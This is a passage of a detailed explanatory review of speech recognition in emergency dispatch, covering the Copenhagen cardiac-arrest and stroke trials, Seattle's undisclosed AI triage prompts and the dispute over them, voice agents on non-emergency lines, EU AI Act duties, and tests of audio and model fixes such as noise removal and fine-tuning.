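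Dispatchers had good reason not to act on the alerts, since 82% of the 2,581 assigned to be shown were false. A dispatcher who sees that many false alarms soon learns to trust the caller's answers more than the alerts. Following every alert would also have meant about 1,500 more ambulances with a full cardiac-arrest response, an increase of 2.7% in all dispatches. That increase seems modest if it means finding a cardiac arrest in time, but an individual dispatcher mostly sees the false alarms. Blomberg and colleagues think that better training and fewer false alarms would have helped.

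The trial also had little room to find a benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. But it included only arrests that the program had flagged, and dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of those. Even perfect recognition with alerts would have been a gain of only 9.5 points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the real difference is

$$2.6\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.931\times 0.069}{318}+\frac{0.905\times 0.095}{336}}\times 100\approx 2.6\pm 4.2\ \text{points}$$

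or from about −1.6 to 6.8. So the trial rules out a large benefit from showing these alerts, while a gain of a few points remains possible. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they did see and become more watchful on the other calls, which would have shrunk the difference.

During the trial, Copenhagen received 226,130 calls, but the program processed only 74.7% of them because its servers were too small for the load and kept going down. It missed every cardiac arrest in the other quarter of calls, however good its transcripts were.

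### How a transcription error becomes a missed patient

Like the 2019 study, the trial reports no WER, so neither shows how many arrests the program missed because of bad transcripts. An invented example shows how the loss would arise. Suppose that a program recognises 80% of cardiac arrests when the transcript contains the key phrase, such as "he's not breathing", and 40% when the recogniser has lost it. If the recogniser loses the phrase in a fifth of these calls, the overall recall is

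$$0.8\times 80\%+0.2\times 40\%=72\%$$

Transcription errors caused a loss of eight points. In general, the loss equals the share of calls whose transcripts lack the phrase multiplied by the number of points that depend on it, here 0.2 × 40. The loss is smaller for a program that relies less on any single phrase.

Nallasamy and colleagues measured this loss on real calls in 2008 by running the same classifier on human and machine transcripts. The classifier sorted single turns of a 911 call into ten types, such as giving an address, asking for an ambulance or answering "no". It was right for 60% of turns with human transcripts and 40% with machine transcripts. "Other" was the largest type, with 371 of the 845 turns in their collection, or 44%. If the mix was the same in both tests, a program that labeled every turn "other" would have beaten the classifier on machine transcripts.

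Their recogniser got about three-quarters of the words right, so why did Copenhagen's programs do so much better? One reason is that a whole call contains far more evidence than a single turn. A caller may say that the patient isn't breathing, repeat it when the dispatcher asks, and then describe blue lips. If the recogniser loses each mention 40% of the time, and the errors are independent, it loses all three in only

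$$0.4^3=6.4\%$$

of calls. In a single turn, the phrase gets one chance. The dispatcher helps too, by asking standard questions in a calm voice close to a good microphone, and those questions are themselves a clue to what the call is about.

The Copenhagen stroke classifier was also trained on machine transcripts. If the recogniser regularly misspells the Danish word for a blood clot the same way, the classifier can learn to associate that misspelling with stroke. A classifier trained only on clean human transcripts would treat it as an unknown word. This may be another reason Whisper's transcripts were no improvement in Copenhagen.

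Sorting calls is easier than transcribing them, which is also why customer-service call routers can work with poor transcripts. But ambulance crews need details such as the house number, and these may be wrong even in a transcript that is good enough to reveal a stroke.

The Copenhagen classifiers are simple by current standards, and a program that mostly ignores word order may struggle with a sentence such as "he said he was fine, but now his arm hangs". Large language models can use the whole sentence. In *Potential of LLMs in Supporting Call-taking Processes of Emergency Dispatch Centers*, Franke, Reuter-Oppermann and Mentler (2026) found that such models did well on their tests even without detailed guidelines. They also advised emergency services to consider carefully whether using these models is justified.

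### Who the averages leave out

Transcription errors aren't spread evenly over callers, and an average recall hides this. In the invented example, the recogniser lost the key phrase in 20% of calls. Suppose that it loses the phrase in 10% of calls from four-fifths of the population and in 60% of calls from the remaining fifth, who speak with an accent it handles badly:

| | Share of calls | Key phrase lost | Recall |
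|---|---|---|---|
| Most callers | 80% | 10% | 76% |
| Callers with the accent | 20% | 60% | 56% |
| Everyone | 100% | 20% | 72% |

The overall recall is still 72%. A centre whose dispatchers recognise 65% of arrests in both groups would see recall rise by seven points on average, and might not notice that the program does worse than its staff for one caller in five. As with failed identity checks, repetition doesn't help these callers much.

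In the Copenhagen stroke study, the program had better recall and precision for patients aged 65 and over than for younger adults, and better precision for men than for women. It outperformed the call handlers in each of these groups. The differences between groups don't necessarily come from transcription, since strokes are much rarer in younger people and may cause less typical symptoms in women.

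The researchers had no data on callers' accents, dialects or first languages, so they couldn't make the same comparison for those. They cite earlier work on call centres that found more transcription errors for non-native speakers, and they expect their own recogniser to make more errors for these speakers too.

The difference could be very large for some callers. *TRIDENT* cites a word error rate of 89% for Whisper on Jamaican Patois, which fine-tuning on Caribbean speech reduced to 30%. The fine-tuning used broadcasts, where people speak more carefully than they do in an emergency. *TRIDENT* also argues that frightened callers shift towards the strongest form of their dialect. If so, a recogniser would do worst with these callers in the most urgent calls, but the two error rates don't test this because they come from ordinary speech.

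## Emergency centres that already use speech recognition

Emergency centres are adopting speech recognition with little published evidence of how well it transcribes their callers. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The figure dates from December and comes from 740 emergency communications professionals. They thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

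The 42% is a loose figure because it includes both centres that transcribe every call and centres that are still comparing products. The respondents were also individuals rather than centres, so a large centre may count several times, and "AI" includes tools that don't process speech.

Another survey, described in Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, separates the uses. Confusingly, it has a 42% of its own, which is the share of centres that did not use AI yet but were interested. At most 58% therefore used it, and this puts a ceiling on each use across all the centres surveyed. One in four centres with AI had live transcription, so the ceiling for that is

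$$0.58\times 25\%\approx 15\%$$

| Use | Share of centres with AI | Share of all centres, at most | Respondents who said it would most relieve their workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live transcription | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| Translation | 19% | 11% | 55% |
| Automated triage or virtual assistants (pilots) | 10% | 6% | 49% |

The article promotes AI in 911 centres, so its figures for demand may be too high, but a promoter has little reason to understate use. Apparently, still only a minority of centres used live transcription, and automated triage was rare.

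### How much each use depends on the transcript

Translation is riskier than transcription alone, because a dispatcher who speaks no Vietnamese can't hear that the recogniser got a Vietnamese caller's words wrong, and the translation program turns those wrong words into fluent English. Recognition errors are also likely to be more frequent than in English, as they were for Vietnamese in Li and Ray's banking calls.

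Recognition errors do less harm in quality review. Supervisors traditionally listen to a small sample of finished calls to check whether staff asked the right questions, and software can review many more. It can also monitor live calls. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, a program alerts supervisors when it detects certain keywords so that they can listen in, according to an infographic by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025). If the software misses a keyword, it does not alert a supervisor, but the caller still has a dispatcher on the line.

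Speech recognition has a larger role when it is used to prompt dispatchers, because the prompts are meant to change what a dispatcher does while the caller is waiting. Seattle is the best-documented American example of this use. The role is largest with voice agents, because no human hears the caller unless the agent transfers the call.

### Voice agents on non-emergency lines

Emergency centres usually also answer a non-emergency number for matters such as noise complaints and lost property. These calls take up much of the staff's time, and many centres can't fill their vacancies. NCJA's *AI bots help understaffed overworked 911 dispatch centers*, a summary from May 2024 or earlier, reported that fewer than a dozen localities in seven states were using or testing AI on such calls.

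Snohomish County, north of Seattle, says Ava, an AI agent made by the company Aurelian, has handled more than 220,000 non-emergency calls (The Next Web, *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call*, 2026). Neighbouring Kitsap County has put Aurelian's system on a new non-emergency line, and GeekWire mentions a similar launch in Washington's Tri-Cities area. In Lake County, Indiana, an agent also named AVA took more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts planned to introduce a multilingual agent gradually (Firehouse, *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026).

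None of these counts measures accuracy. An agent that writes down the wrong street for a noise complaint has still "handled" the call.

The more serious risk is a caller who dials the ordinary number with a real emergency. The agent then has to recognise the emergency from what it hears and pass the call to a human. Suppose, with invented rates, that one call in 200 is an emergency and the agent fails to notice 2% of these. Over 220,000 calls, that makes

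$$220{,}000\times\frac{1}{200}\times 0.02=22$$

missed emergencies. Both rates could be much lower in practice. A county could work them out from its own recordings, and they would tell residents a good deal more than the number of calls handled.

New Orleans uses an AI agent to answer some emergency calls. When a crash blocks a busy road, dozens of drivers may report it and delay other callers. Knutsson (2026) writes in *AI may answer some New Orleans 911 calls* that the city's system, from Carbyne, takes only reports of crashes the centre already knows about, and only when human call-takers are busy. Some news coverage gave readers the impression that AI was replacing dispatchers, which TechSpot sought to correct in *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers*.

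Even for the narrow job of identifying repeat calls, the system needs the location of the crash, which recognisers often get wrong. If a driver reports a second crash two exits further on and the recogniser transcribes the exit incorrectly, the system could treat the new crash as a repeat of the old one. The phone's location data may prevent this, but callers often report a crash after they have driven past it.

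Professionals are cautious about going further. April Heinze, an operations and standards executive at NENA, said in Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance* that people reporting an emergency should hear a reassuring and competent human voice.

### Seattle, from finished calls to live prompts

The Seattle Fire Department has worked with Corti, the company whose software Copenhagen tested, since before the pandemic. Most of this account comes from *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), a Seattle Times investigation. Corti first listened to Seattle calls to test whether its software could detect cardiac arrests. In 2019, they signed an agreement giving Corti access to 911 calls as training material.

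At first the department used the AI only to check finished calls. Corti's *Seattle's Emergency Services*, a page aimed at customers, explains that this appealed because staff could reliably review only 0.25% of calls, or about one a day. The city's emergency medical service handled 149,000 calls a year, and each review took 30 to 40 minutes. Staff mostly picked calls that somebody had complained about.

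The same page attributes a 13% decrease in "stroke calls", apparently meaning their length, to Corti's software. Dispatchers reached the important facts sooner because the department had used the software's editing tool to reword and reorder its questions. The result is useful if it holds up, but it came from better questions and provides little evidence about live speech recognition.

Seattle opened a nurse line for callers with minor problems in February 2022, according to Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance*. Dispatchers transfer them to a call centre in Texas run by the parent company of American Medical Response, the city's ambulance contractor. The nurses can give advice, arrange a video consultation, book a car to a clinic or order an ambulance. At the same time, the department exempted nurse-ordered ambulances from the city's time limits and stopped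 tracking how long they take.

Two months later, Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911 with knee pain. A dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, and she waited more than ten hours for an ambulance despite calling back several times. According to her estate, she died without receiving care. Corti's live prompts started 20 months after her call, so they played no part in her death. The case is still relevant because it shows how a transfer can harm a patient, and the rules that allowed the long wait remain in place.

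The live prompts began in December 2023. Since then the software has analysed every 911 medical call, and it shows the dispatcher a message when it rates a call as suitable for the nurse line. Dispatchers may ignore the message without penalty. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told the city council that the prompts depend on both the caller's words and "the pace, the tone, the tenor" (Beekman, in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). If so, an accurate transcript would not be enough to make the prompts reliable, because distress, age or a stroke can also change how a caller sounds.

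The effect of a transcription error depends on what the software prompts dispatchers to do. In Copenhagen, losing a key phrase could prevent a warning from reaching the dispatcher. Seattle's prompts suggest a slower response, so a lost phrase could produce a prompt that a good transcript would have prevented. This could happen if a caller says, "My knee hurts and I'm short of breath", and the recogniser transcribes only the words about the knee. Whether it does depends on how much evidence the software needs before it classifies a problem as minor, which neither Corti nor the department has published.

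### More transfers, but no more consistency

In August 2024, Corti published a statement by the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, that real-time prompting had increased referrals to nurse lines by over 50%. When Beekman asked about this in 2026, a department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32%. A Corti spokesperson added that the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

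Even the corrected figure is weak evidence of the software's effect. It compares two periods, and the nurse line was less than two years old when the prompts began, so transfers may have been growing anyway as dispatchers got used to the line.

The increase also doesn't show how often dispatchers follow the prompts, although The Next Web infers from it that they do so more often than not. For example, transfers might have risen from 1,000 a year to 1,320, with the prompts causing all 320 extra transfers. Dispatchers would have followed 80% of the suggestions if the software had suggested transferring 400 calls they would otherwise have kept, but only 8% if it had suggested transferring 4,000. To show the actual rate, the department would have to publish how many prompts appeared and what dispatchers did next.

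Sending more people to nurses was not the stated purpose in any case. The department wanted dispatchers to pick such calls more consistently, because some used the nurse line much more than others. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that this had not happened. Both results are compatible, as another invented example shows:

| | Before the prompts | After a 32% rise |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher A transfers | 4% of calls | 5.3% |
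| Dispatcher B transfers | 12% of calls | 15.8% |
| Gap | 8 points | 10.5 points |

A caller with a sore knee is still three times as likely to end up with a nurse if B answers. Sayre nevertheless considered the system validated and named more serious calls as the next step. That seems premature, because the prompts had not achieved their goal on the mildest calls.

### The disclosure and the dispute

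The department confirmed the live prompts in late May 2026, two months after the newspaper started asking, and the story appeared on 14 June. Callers had never been told that software was analysing their calls. The city had not assessed the software under its surveillance ordinance, which requires a review of technology that observes people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The department was paying Corti about $260,000 a year and had no figures to share on whether patients were better or worse off.

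The Next Web added in its headline that "nobody was told", which is slightly overstated. Corti had advertised its work in Seattle for years, and The Urbanist had listed the company among the city's AI pilots. But callers don't learn about the system from press releases, and they have little choice of emergency service.

The department's defence is mainly that its trained dispatchers follow its protocols and decide every call, with or without a prompt. Corti says its role is to support that work. Scoggins also pointed to a shortage of crews, telling the council that "we can see a rapidly rising call load" at a hearing covered by KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). An ambulance taking someone with a sprained ankle to hospital isn't available for a heart attack, so diverting minor cases can help other patients even if it doesn't help the caller.

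Critics object mainly to the lack of checks. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued that people wrongly sent away from 911 have a right to know how it happened. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist there, found it unclear whether the system was good or bad and wanted far more information. *In Seattle, 911 Uses “AI” to Process Your Calls* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) calls for the city to end the contract. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, had long used automatic transcription of emergency calls as her example of a nightmare use of language technology. She and Muldowney argue that nobody can rely on such a system without testing it on every accent, age group and disability found among callers, and on people who are upset.

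Bender and Muldowney are right that the tests are missing. They also say that the system is sure to affect people outside the linguistic mainstream disproportionately. Accent gaps measured elsewhere make that a well-founded expectation for Seattle, but nobody has measured the effect there yet. They acknowledge that this use avoids one familiar problem, since a prompt about the nurse line doesn't depend on spelling a street name correctly.

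In September, the council's public safety committee questioned the department. Scoggins repeated that dispatchers stay in control, and officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the program but gave no details. Sayre is a professor there, so it will matter who runs the evaluation and whether the city publishes it. American Medical Response had settled the lawsuit over Hogan's death by September.

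In November, the newspaper reported that a city technology officer had warned the department in 2019 that AI on medical calls could reinforce bias, and had recommended that it plan to share details with the public. Her recommendations apparently led to almost no action, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the memo named accents, disabilities and race as possible sources of bias, and that experts now want Seattle to suspend the prompts until it has completed a public evaluation. The memo concerned an experiment from when the department used AI only on finished calls, which makes it more striking that nobody seems to have returned to the warning before the software went live.

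Seattle has treated a newer Corti product quite differently. Ambulance crews are piloting an app that transcribes their conversations with patients and extracts medical details for the record. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) sets out the safeguards:

| | Note-taking app for ambulance crews | Live prompts on 911 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Do people know? | Crews tell patients before they start it | The department did not tell callers |
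| Can they refuse? | Yes | No |
| Who checks the text? | The crew corrects the transcript, then the extracted details | No published check |
| Published city assessment | Yes, August 2026 | None before the prompts went live |

The assessment acknowledges that transcription errors in healthcare can be "life impacting" and treats the crew's own notes as the reference. The app is supposed to correct the spelling of medications, but this helps only if the recogniser identified the right drug. If it transcribes "clonidine" as "Klonopin", the record will name the wrong drug with no spelling error to flag it, and the crew will have to notice the mistake.

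### What would connect a transcription error to a patient

Neither Corti nor the department has published an error rate for Seattle calls, so nobody can say whether transcription has harmed or helped any patient there. An investigator would need five things to determine this for one call: the recording, the software's transcript, the prompt, the dispatcher's decision and the patient's outcome. The outcome is often missing because the city doesn't track ambulances that nurses order, and Scoggins described such calls as "now out of our system".

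A review of transferred calls would be a start, but a small one could give false comfort. If a share *p* of transferred callers really needed an ambulance at once, the chance that *n* randomly chosen calls contain no such caller is

$$(1-p)^n$$

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a review of 300 calls that found nothing wrong would still be compatible with a rate of 1%. A 1% rate across the roughly 7,400 transferred calls that Firehouse mentions would be about 74 people.

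Such a review would also count mistakes that dispatchers would have made without the software. The department could isolate the effect of the prompts by hiding them on a random half of calls, as Copenhagen did with its cardiac-arrest alerts. It could then compare transcripts with recordings of the calls that went wrong to see how many of the mistakes began with a wrongly transcribed word.

### Reported failures elsewhere

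No public report seems to trace a wrong dispatch to a transcription error at an emergency centre. Two cases might be mistaken for examples.

Seattle's emergency centre uses a system made by Corti. The OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, links the system to delayed responses and at least one wrongful-death lawsuit. The only such lawsuit in the Seattle coverage concerns Hogan, who died before the system's prompts existed. The entry is labelled as AI-generated. Incidents in such databases are worth checking against the original reports before they are counted.

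The other is a lawsuit by the family of a Pennsylvania firefighter who died by suicide. Nicol (2026), in *Allegheny County, PA, Firefighter Found Dead after AI Chatbot Answered National Suicide*, reports the family's claim that an AI chatbot responded to his plans with questions about his pain level and a survey. If true, this was a terrible failure, but the complaint is about the chatbot's replies, not speech recognition errors.

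The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that transcription errors are harmless. A wrong transcript does no harm if the dispatcher heard the caller correctly, so nobody complains about it. If the error does contribute to a bad decision, reviewers will see the dispatcher's decision but may never open the transcript. Outsiders cannot easily check because the recordings are confidential.

### Legal and professional rules

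The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software as high-risk if it is meant to evaluate and classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical help, or triage emergency patients. A program that suggests which callers can do without an ambulance would clearly fall into this category. A speech recogniser that only transcribes the call might not, because the Act exempts some tools that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment.

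The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to test them on data that represent the people concerned, keep logs, and make human oversight possible. They must also state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in its instructions. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so a word error rate of 40% would not in itself be illegal if the maker could justify it as appropriate for the purpose. The instructions go to the centre that buys the system, and the public may never see them. Centres have to inform people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. Seattle does not inform its callers, which would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

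These duties do not apply yet, because EU lawmakers postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities that already have such systems have until August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. A separate rule, which took effect in August 2026 as planned, requires voice agents to make clear to callers that they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious.

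American guidance is much more general. NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a set of case studies from the federal telecommunications agency, describes AI as a decision-support tool. Holcomb, who chairs a working group on next-generation 911, describes it the same way in *SAFECOM and National Council of Statewide Interoperability Coordinators (NCSWIC) develop Artificial Intelligence* and adds that adopting it requires significant evaluation. No national standard appears to set a maximum error rate for speech recognition on 911 calls or to prescribe how a centre should test it. Using AI as decision support also leaves the responsibility with the dispatcher, who cannot know how often the software is wrong unless somebody has measured it.

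In 2015, APCO International, an association of public-safety communications staff, and NENA issued a standard for checking staff's work. It asks centres to review at least 2% of their calls where they can. Seattle reviewed 0.25%, an eighth of that. At 149,000 calls a year, 2% would be 2,980 calls, and reviewers could correct the transcripts while listening to the recordings. A group that makes up a twentieth of callers would contribute about 150 of those calls, enough for a first estimate of whether the recogniser does worse on that group's calls.

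## Tests of changes to the audio and the model

A centre whose recogniser makes too many mistakes can improve the sound it receives, retrain the recogniser or correct the text afterwards. Engineers have tested all three approaches, but mostly on simulated phone audio or on recordings that never passed through a phone. They also tend to report only overall WER, without separate scores for addresses or symptoms.

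### Wideband calls

The most direct remedy is to keep the frequencies above 4 kHz. In the simulation by Bauer and colleagues, a wideband mobile codec lowered WER by a relative 7% or so. They cite larger gains from two earlier experiments on noisy speech, where raising the sampling rate from 8 to 16 kHz improved recognition by 14% and 16%. All these results are at least 12 years old, and none comes from calls to a real service.

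The tests also don't score names and codes separately from other words. Wideband audio should help most with names and codes, because a spelled surname gives no context for working out a lost "s", but this inference is untested.

On mobile networks the extra audio bandwidth requires little additional data, since AMR-WB at 12.65 kbit/s uses about as much as AMR at 12.2. However, every link in the call has to support it. A centre can replace a recorder that stores only 8,000 samples a second, but it can't upgrade a caller's landline, so it would need a recogniser that handles both kinds of audio. Callers on old lines would gain nothing, and the accuracy gap between them and everyone else would grow.

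### Training on damaged recordings

If the phone line can't be improved, engineers can train the recogniser on artificially degraded speech, so they don't have to transcribe any calls. They take clean recordings with known transcripts, pass copies through a codec, add noise or delete packets, and train the recogniser to produce the original text from the damaged audio.

Adding noise and echo to the training audio gave a disappointing result in one test. In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, Gündüz (2026) fine-tuned Whisper turbo on about 1,000 hours of Turkish audio, then trained that model further on 662 hours, with noise or room echo added to 45% of the clips. The table shows WER in per cent on another team's test, which has 100 read sentences, each in 20 versions with different amounts of noise and Opus compression.

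| Model | Clean | Noise | Opus | Noise and Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper turbo, unmodified | 6.6 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 13.0 |
| Fine-tuned on Turkish | 9.2 | 12.0 | 9.4 | 15.6 |
| Then trained further with noise and echo | 8.0 | 11.9 | 9.0 | 15.2 |

The extra training helped most on clean speech and hardly at all on noisy speech, even though it was meant to help with noise. The unmodified model beat both others in every column, perhaps because OpenAI had already trained it on a huge amount of noisy audio from the web. The extra training included no codecs, so the test doesn't show whether training on codec-damaged audio would help. More encouragingly, Zolkepli's word-timing program, which learned partly from phone-like audio, lost very little accuracy on narrowband speech.

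Training on simulated packet loss can teach a recogniser to write words for which it has no evidence. This happens if an engineer deletes the packets containing "not" from "he is not breathing" but keeps the full sentence as the correct answer. Such training may lower WER, since missing words are often predictable, but it also makes hallucination more likely.

*An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (2026) tested a recogniser for air-traffic radio trained on real recordings, with and without synthetic ones. Adding the synthetic speech reduced wrong and extra words but left the number of missing words essentially unchanged. This illustrates a limit of such training, which can teach a model the phrases pilots use but can't restore words that the radio cut off.

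Engineers can apply the same idea to the program that reads the transcript. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a program reads ambulance crews' reports and predicts which hospital area and specialty the patient needs. Leaving deliberately garbled examples out of its training lowered the average F1 by 6.6 points for the area and 10.6 for the specialty. Copenhagen's stroke classifier had a similar advantage because it was trained on machine transcripts, including their mistakes.

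### Mixing narrowband and wideband training audio

A centre that receives both narrowband and wideband calls might train one recogniser on both. Bauer and colleagues tried this for a company with many old narrowband recordings and only a few wideband ones. They used 42 hours of narrowband and 14 hours of wideband speech, all with simulated mobile codecs.

| Training audio | WER on the test speech |
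|---|---|
| 56 hours, all wideband | 36.83% |
| Mixed, with the true high frequencies restored to the narrowband part | 38.05% |
| Mixed, with estimated high frequencies added to the narrowband part | 38.83% |
| 56 hours, all narrowband (tested on narrowband speech) | 39.58% |
| Mixed, narrowband part converted to 16 kHz with nothing added | 39.95% |
| Mixed, everything reduced to 8 kHz | 39.95% |
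| 14 hours of wideband only | 42.83% |

Mixing narrowband and wideband audio worked much better than using the 14 wideband hours alone. But without restored high frequencies, mixing was slightly worse than using narrowband throughout, so the company would have gained nothing from its new wideband calls.

Current recognisers have the opposite shortage, because they are trained mainly on wideband audio from the web and on comparatively few phone calls. The German result is therefore a poor guide to how much narrowband speech a modern model needs, and the experiment would be worth repeating.

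### Rebuilding the high frequencies

Bandwidth extension software estimates the high frequencies missing from a narrowband recording of a voice and adds them. The version by Bauer and colleagues chose among 24 templates for the missing band and reserved eight of them for "s" and "z". Newer programs use neural networks trained on many pairs of narrowband and wideband recordings.

However good the software is, it can't add information about what the caller said. Let *W* be the words, *Y* the narrowband audio and *Z* the rebuilt audio. Because the software computes *Z* from *Y* alone, information theory guarantees that

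$$I(W;Z)\le I(W;Y)$$

where *I* measures how much the audio reduces uncertainty about the words. Suppose that a caller spells a name and one faint hiss is an "s" with 60% probability and an "f" with 40%. Software that always adds the likelier high frequencies produces a crisp "s", and in four cases out of ten it is the wrong letter. The original hiss at least sounded doubtful.

*UBGAN* (2025) describes a program that fills in a missing frequency band either by guessing it or by using a 0.2 kbit/s description computed from the original speech. For most codecs, the description improved sound quality considerably more than guessing did. A centre can't obtain such a description from an ordinary narrowband call.

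Bandwidth extension can still lower WER. In *CIS-BWE* (2025), the recogniser DeepSpeech had the following error rates on recordings of people reading sentences:

| Audio | WER |
|---|---|
| 8,000 samples a second | 6.1% |
| The same, with rebuilt high frequencies | 3.9% |
| Original with 16,000 samples a second | 2.1% |

The rebuilt audio recovered about 55% of the loss. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because DeepSpeech, a system from 2020, was designed for wideband audio and handles narrowband speech badly. The software converts the sound into the wideband form that DeepSpeech was designed for. A recogniser trained on phone calls wouldn't need this conversion and would probably gain much less from it.

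A newer program, *UDSS-BWE* (2026), reduced WER by more, from 90% to 13.6%. But its test used audio with 4,000 samples a second, half the rate of a phone call, and the recogniser was again DeepSpeech. A centre cannot tell from either test how well a current recogniser would work on a call that has been through a codec.

The German experiment is closer to telephony. It added the rebuilt frequency band to the training audio and tested on speech that was already wideband. The best version achieved more than half of the possible gain, which was only 1.9 points. It also used known transcripts to find where an "s" or "z" occurred, and no transcript exists yet during a live call.

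### Removing noise before recognition

Many companies clean up the sound before they transcribe it, which seems obviously sensible. With current recognisers it often makes the transcript worse.

Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, made nine noisy versions of each of 500 recordings of mock medical consultations. They transcribed the originals and the noisy versions with four recognisers, before and after treatment with MetricGAN+, a widely used noise remover. Noise removal raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and audio version. The table shows WER in per cent with hospital noise 10 dB below the voice, after the researchers standardised units, numbers and similar spellings.

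| Recogniser | Noisy | After noise removal |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.8 | 25.8 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet | 10.9 | 16.8 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.3 | 12.3 |
| Parrotlet-a, a medical recogniser for India | 4.2 | 9.2 |

Whisper's error rate was 6.5% when the same noise was almost inaudible, so the noise raised it by a little over two points and the noise removal raised it by 17. Noise removal increased the error rate even on recordings with no added noise, by 1.3 to 3.2 points.

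Part of the explanation lies in how such software works. It cuts the sound into small tiles, each covering a narrow band of frequencies for a few hundredths of a second, and turns down the tiles that look noisy. If a tile contains speech *S* and noise *N* and the software multiplies it by *M*, the result is

$$M\,(S+N)=MS+MN$$

The software turns down the tiles where noise dominates. This is pleasant for a listener, but it doesn't uncover any speech, because the ratio of speech to noise within each tile stays the same. If a faint "f" looks like noise, the software turns it down too. A person can tolerate that because the rest of the sentence makes up for it. A recogniser may not, because its training data included a lot of noisy speech but probably little speech with sounds missing.

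Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026), in *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, found the same thing with SAM-Audio, a different program that extracts a voice from a mixture on request. It brought the sound wave closer to the clean original in 72% of 824 noisy English clips, but Whisper base's WER rose from 10.5% to 21.7%, and the WER of the tiny and medium versions also rose by about ten points. The results for two other versions are unusable because their WER exceeded 100% even before noise removal, which must have had some other cause.

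Noise removal can also reduce errors. Islam and colleagues cite work in which a noise remover cut errors by more than 30% on a standard noisy test set, and in which echo cancellation improved even more on older methods. They attribute these results to careful design of the whole processing chain. Neither of the two new studies used phone audio, and Chondhekar and colleagues added no background noise louder than 10 dB below the voice. The balance of benefit and harm could be different near 0 dB, where the noise is about as loud as the voice and recognisers start to fail even without noise removal.

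A centre usually can't stop the caller's handset from suppressing noise, but it can avoid suppressing it again by sending the recogniser the recording as it arrived and keeping any cleaned-up version for human listeners. Voice activity detection is different because it doesn't alter the speech it lets through.

### Fine-tuning on recordings from the service

Fine-tuning lets a recogniser learn a service's vocabulary, accents and audio together. It is also the only remedy tested on real emergency audio. It lowered WER by five points on nine Norwegian emergency calls and by almost half on Chicago police radio. On the police radio, it also eliminated most confusions between digits, so recognition of key terms improved along with WER.

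Fine-tuning can make a recogniser better on audio like its training recordings and worse on everything else. Gündüz showed this in Kazakh. He fine-tuned two recognisers, Whisper large-v3 and Meta's MMS, on the same 12.5 hours of speech recorded by volunteers. He used the same method for both and adjusted a similar share of each model, about 2%. Then he tested them on five other kinds of recording. The table shows the change in WER in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement.

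| Test recordings | Whisper | MMS |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | −10.0 | −3.5 |
| Television news | +1.8 | −4.4 |
| Radio | +3.6 | −3.4 |
| Talk shows | +6.6 | −1.5 |
| Podcasts | +6.7 | −2.9 |
| All five | +2.2 | −3.5 |

Whisper improved on formal speeches, which resemble the volunteers' careful delivery, but got worse as the speech became more casual. Emergency calls are at the casual end. MMS improved on every type of speech. Gündüz repeated the experiment twice with different random settings and got nearly the same averages.

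He suspects the cause is the part of Whisper that writes the text. It relies on the words already written, so it can fit the phrasing of the training recordings too closely, whereas MMS has no such part. That seems plausible, but the two models also differ in size, training data and how well they handled Kazakh to begin with. None of the recordings were phone calls, and he didn't score key terms.

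His Turkish model shows how easily a developer can miss this problem. It came first on a public leaderboard, with a WER of 9.0% on media speech compared with 11.9% for the best unmodified model, but on the other team's test it did worse than the unmodified model it was built from. A later version also scored better than unmodified Whisper on a small in-house test of 120 clips per category, because those clips came from the same sources as the training audio. A centre that fine-tunes on its own calls should therefore keep some test calls from a different source, such as a neighbouring centre or a different recorder.

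Fine-tuning a model on one language can also make it less accurate in another. Gündüz cites an experiment in which fine-tuning Whisper on twelve hours of Irish raised its WER on English audiobooks from 3.7% to 8.8%. A loss like that would make the fine-tuned model a poor choice for a bilingual emergency line.

He avoided most of the damage in a later Turkish model by starting from a larger version of Whisper, using more varied audio and averaging several saved versions of the model from training. This model beat unmodified Whisper by 3.3 points on speech resembling its training data and matched it on independent read speech (8.2% against 8.3%). Because he made all three changes together, the results don't show which one mattered.

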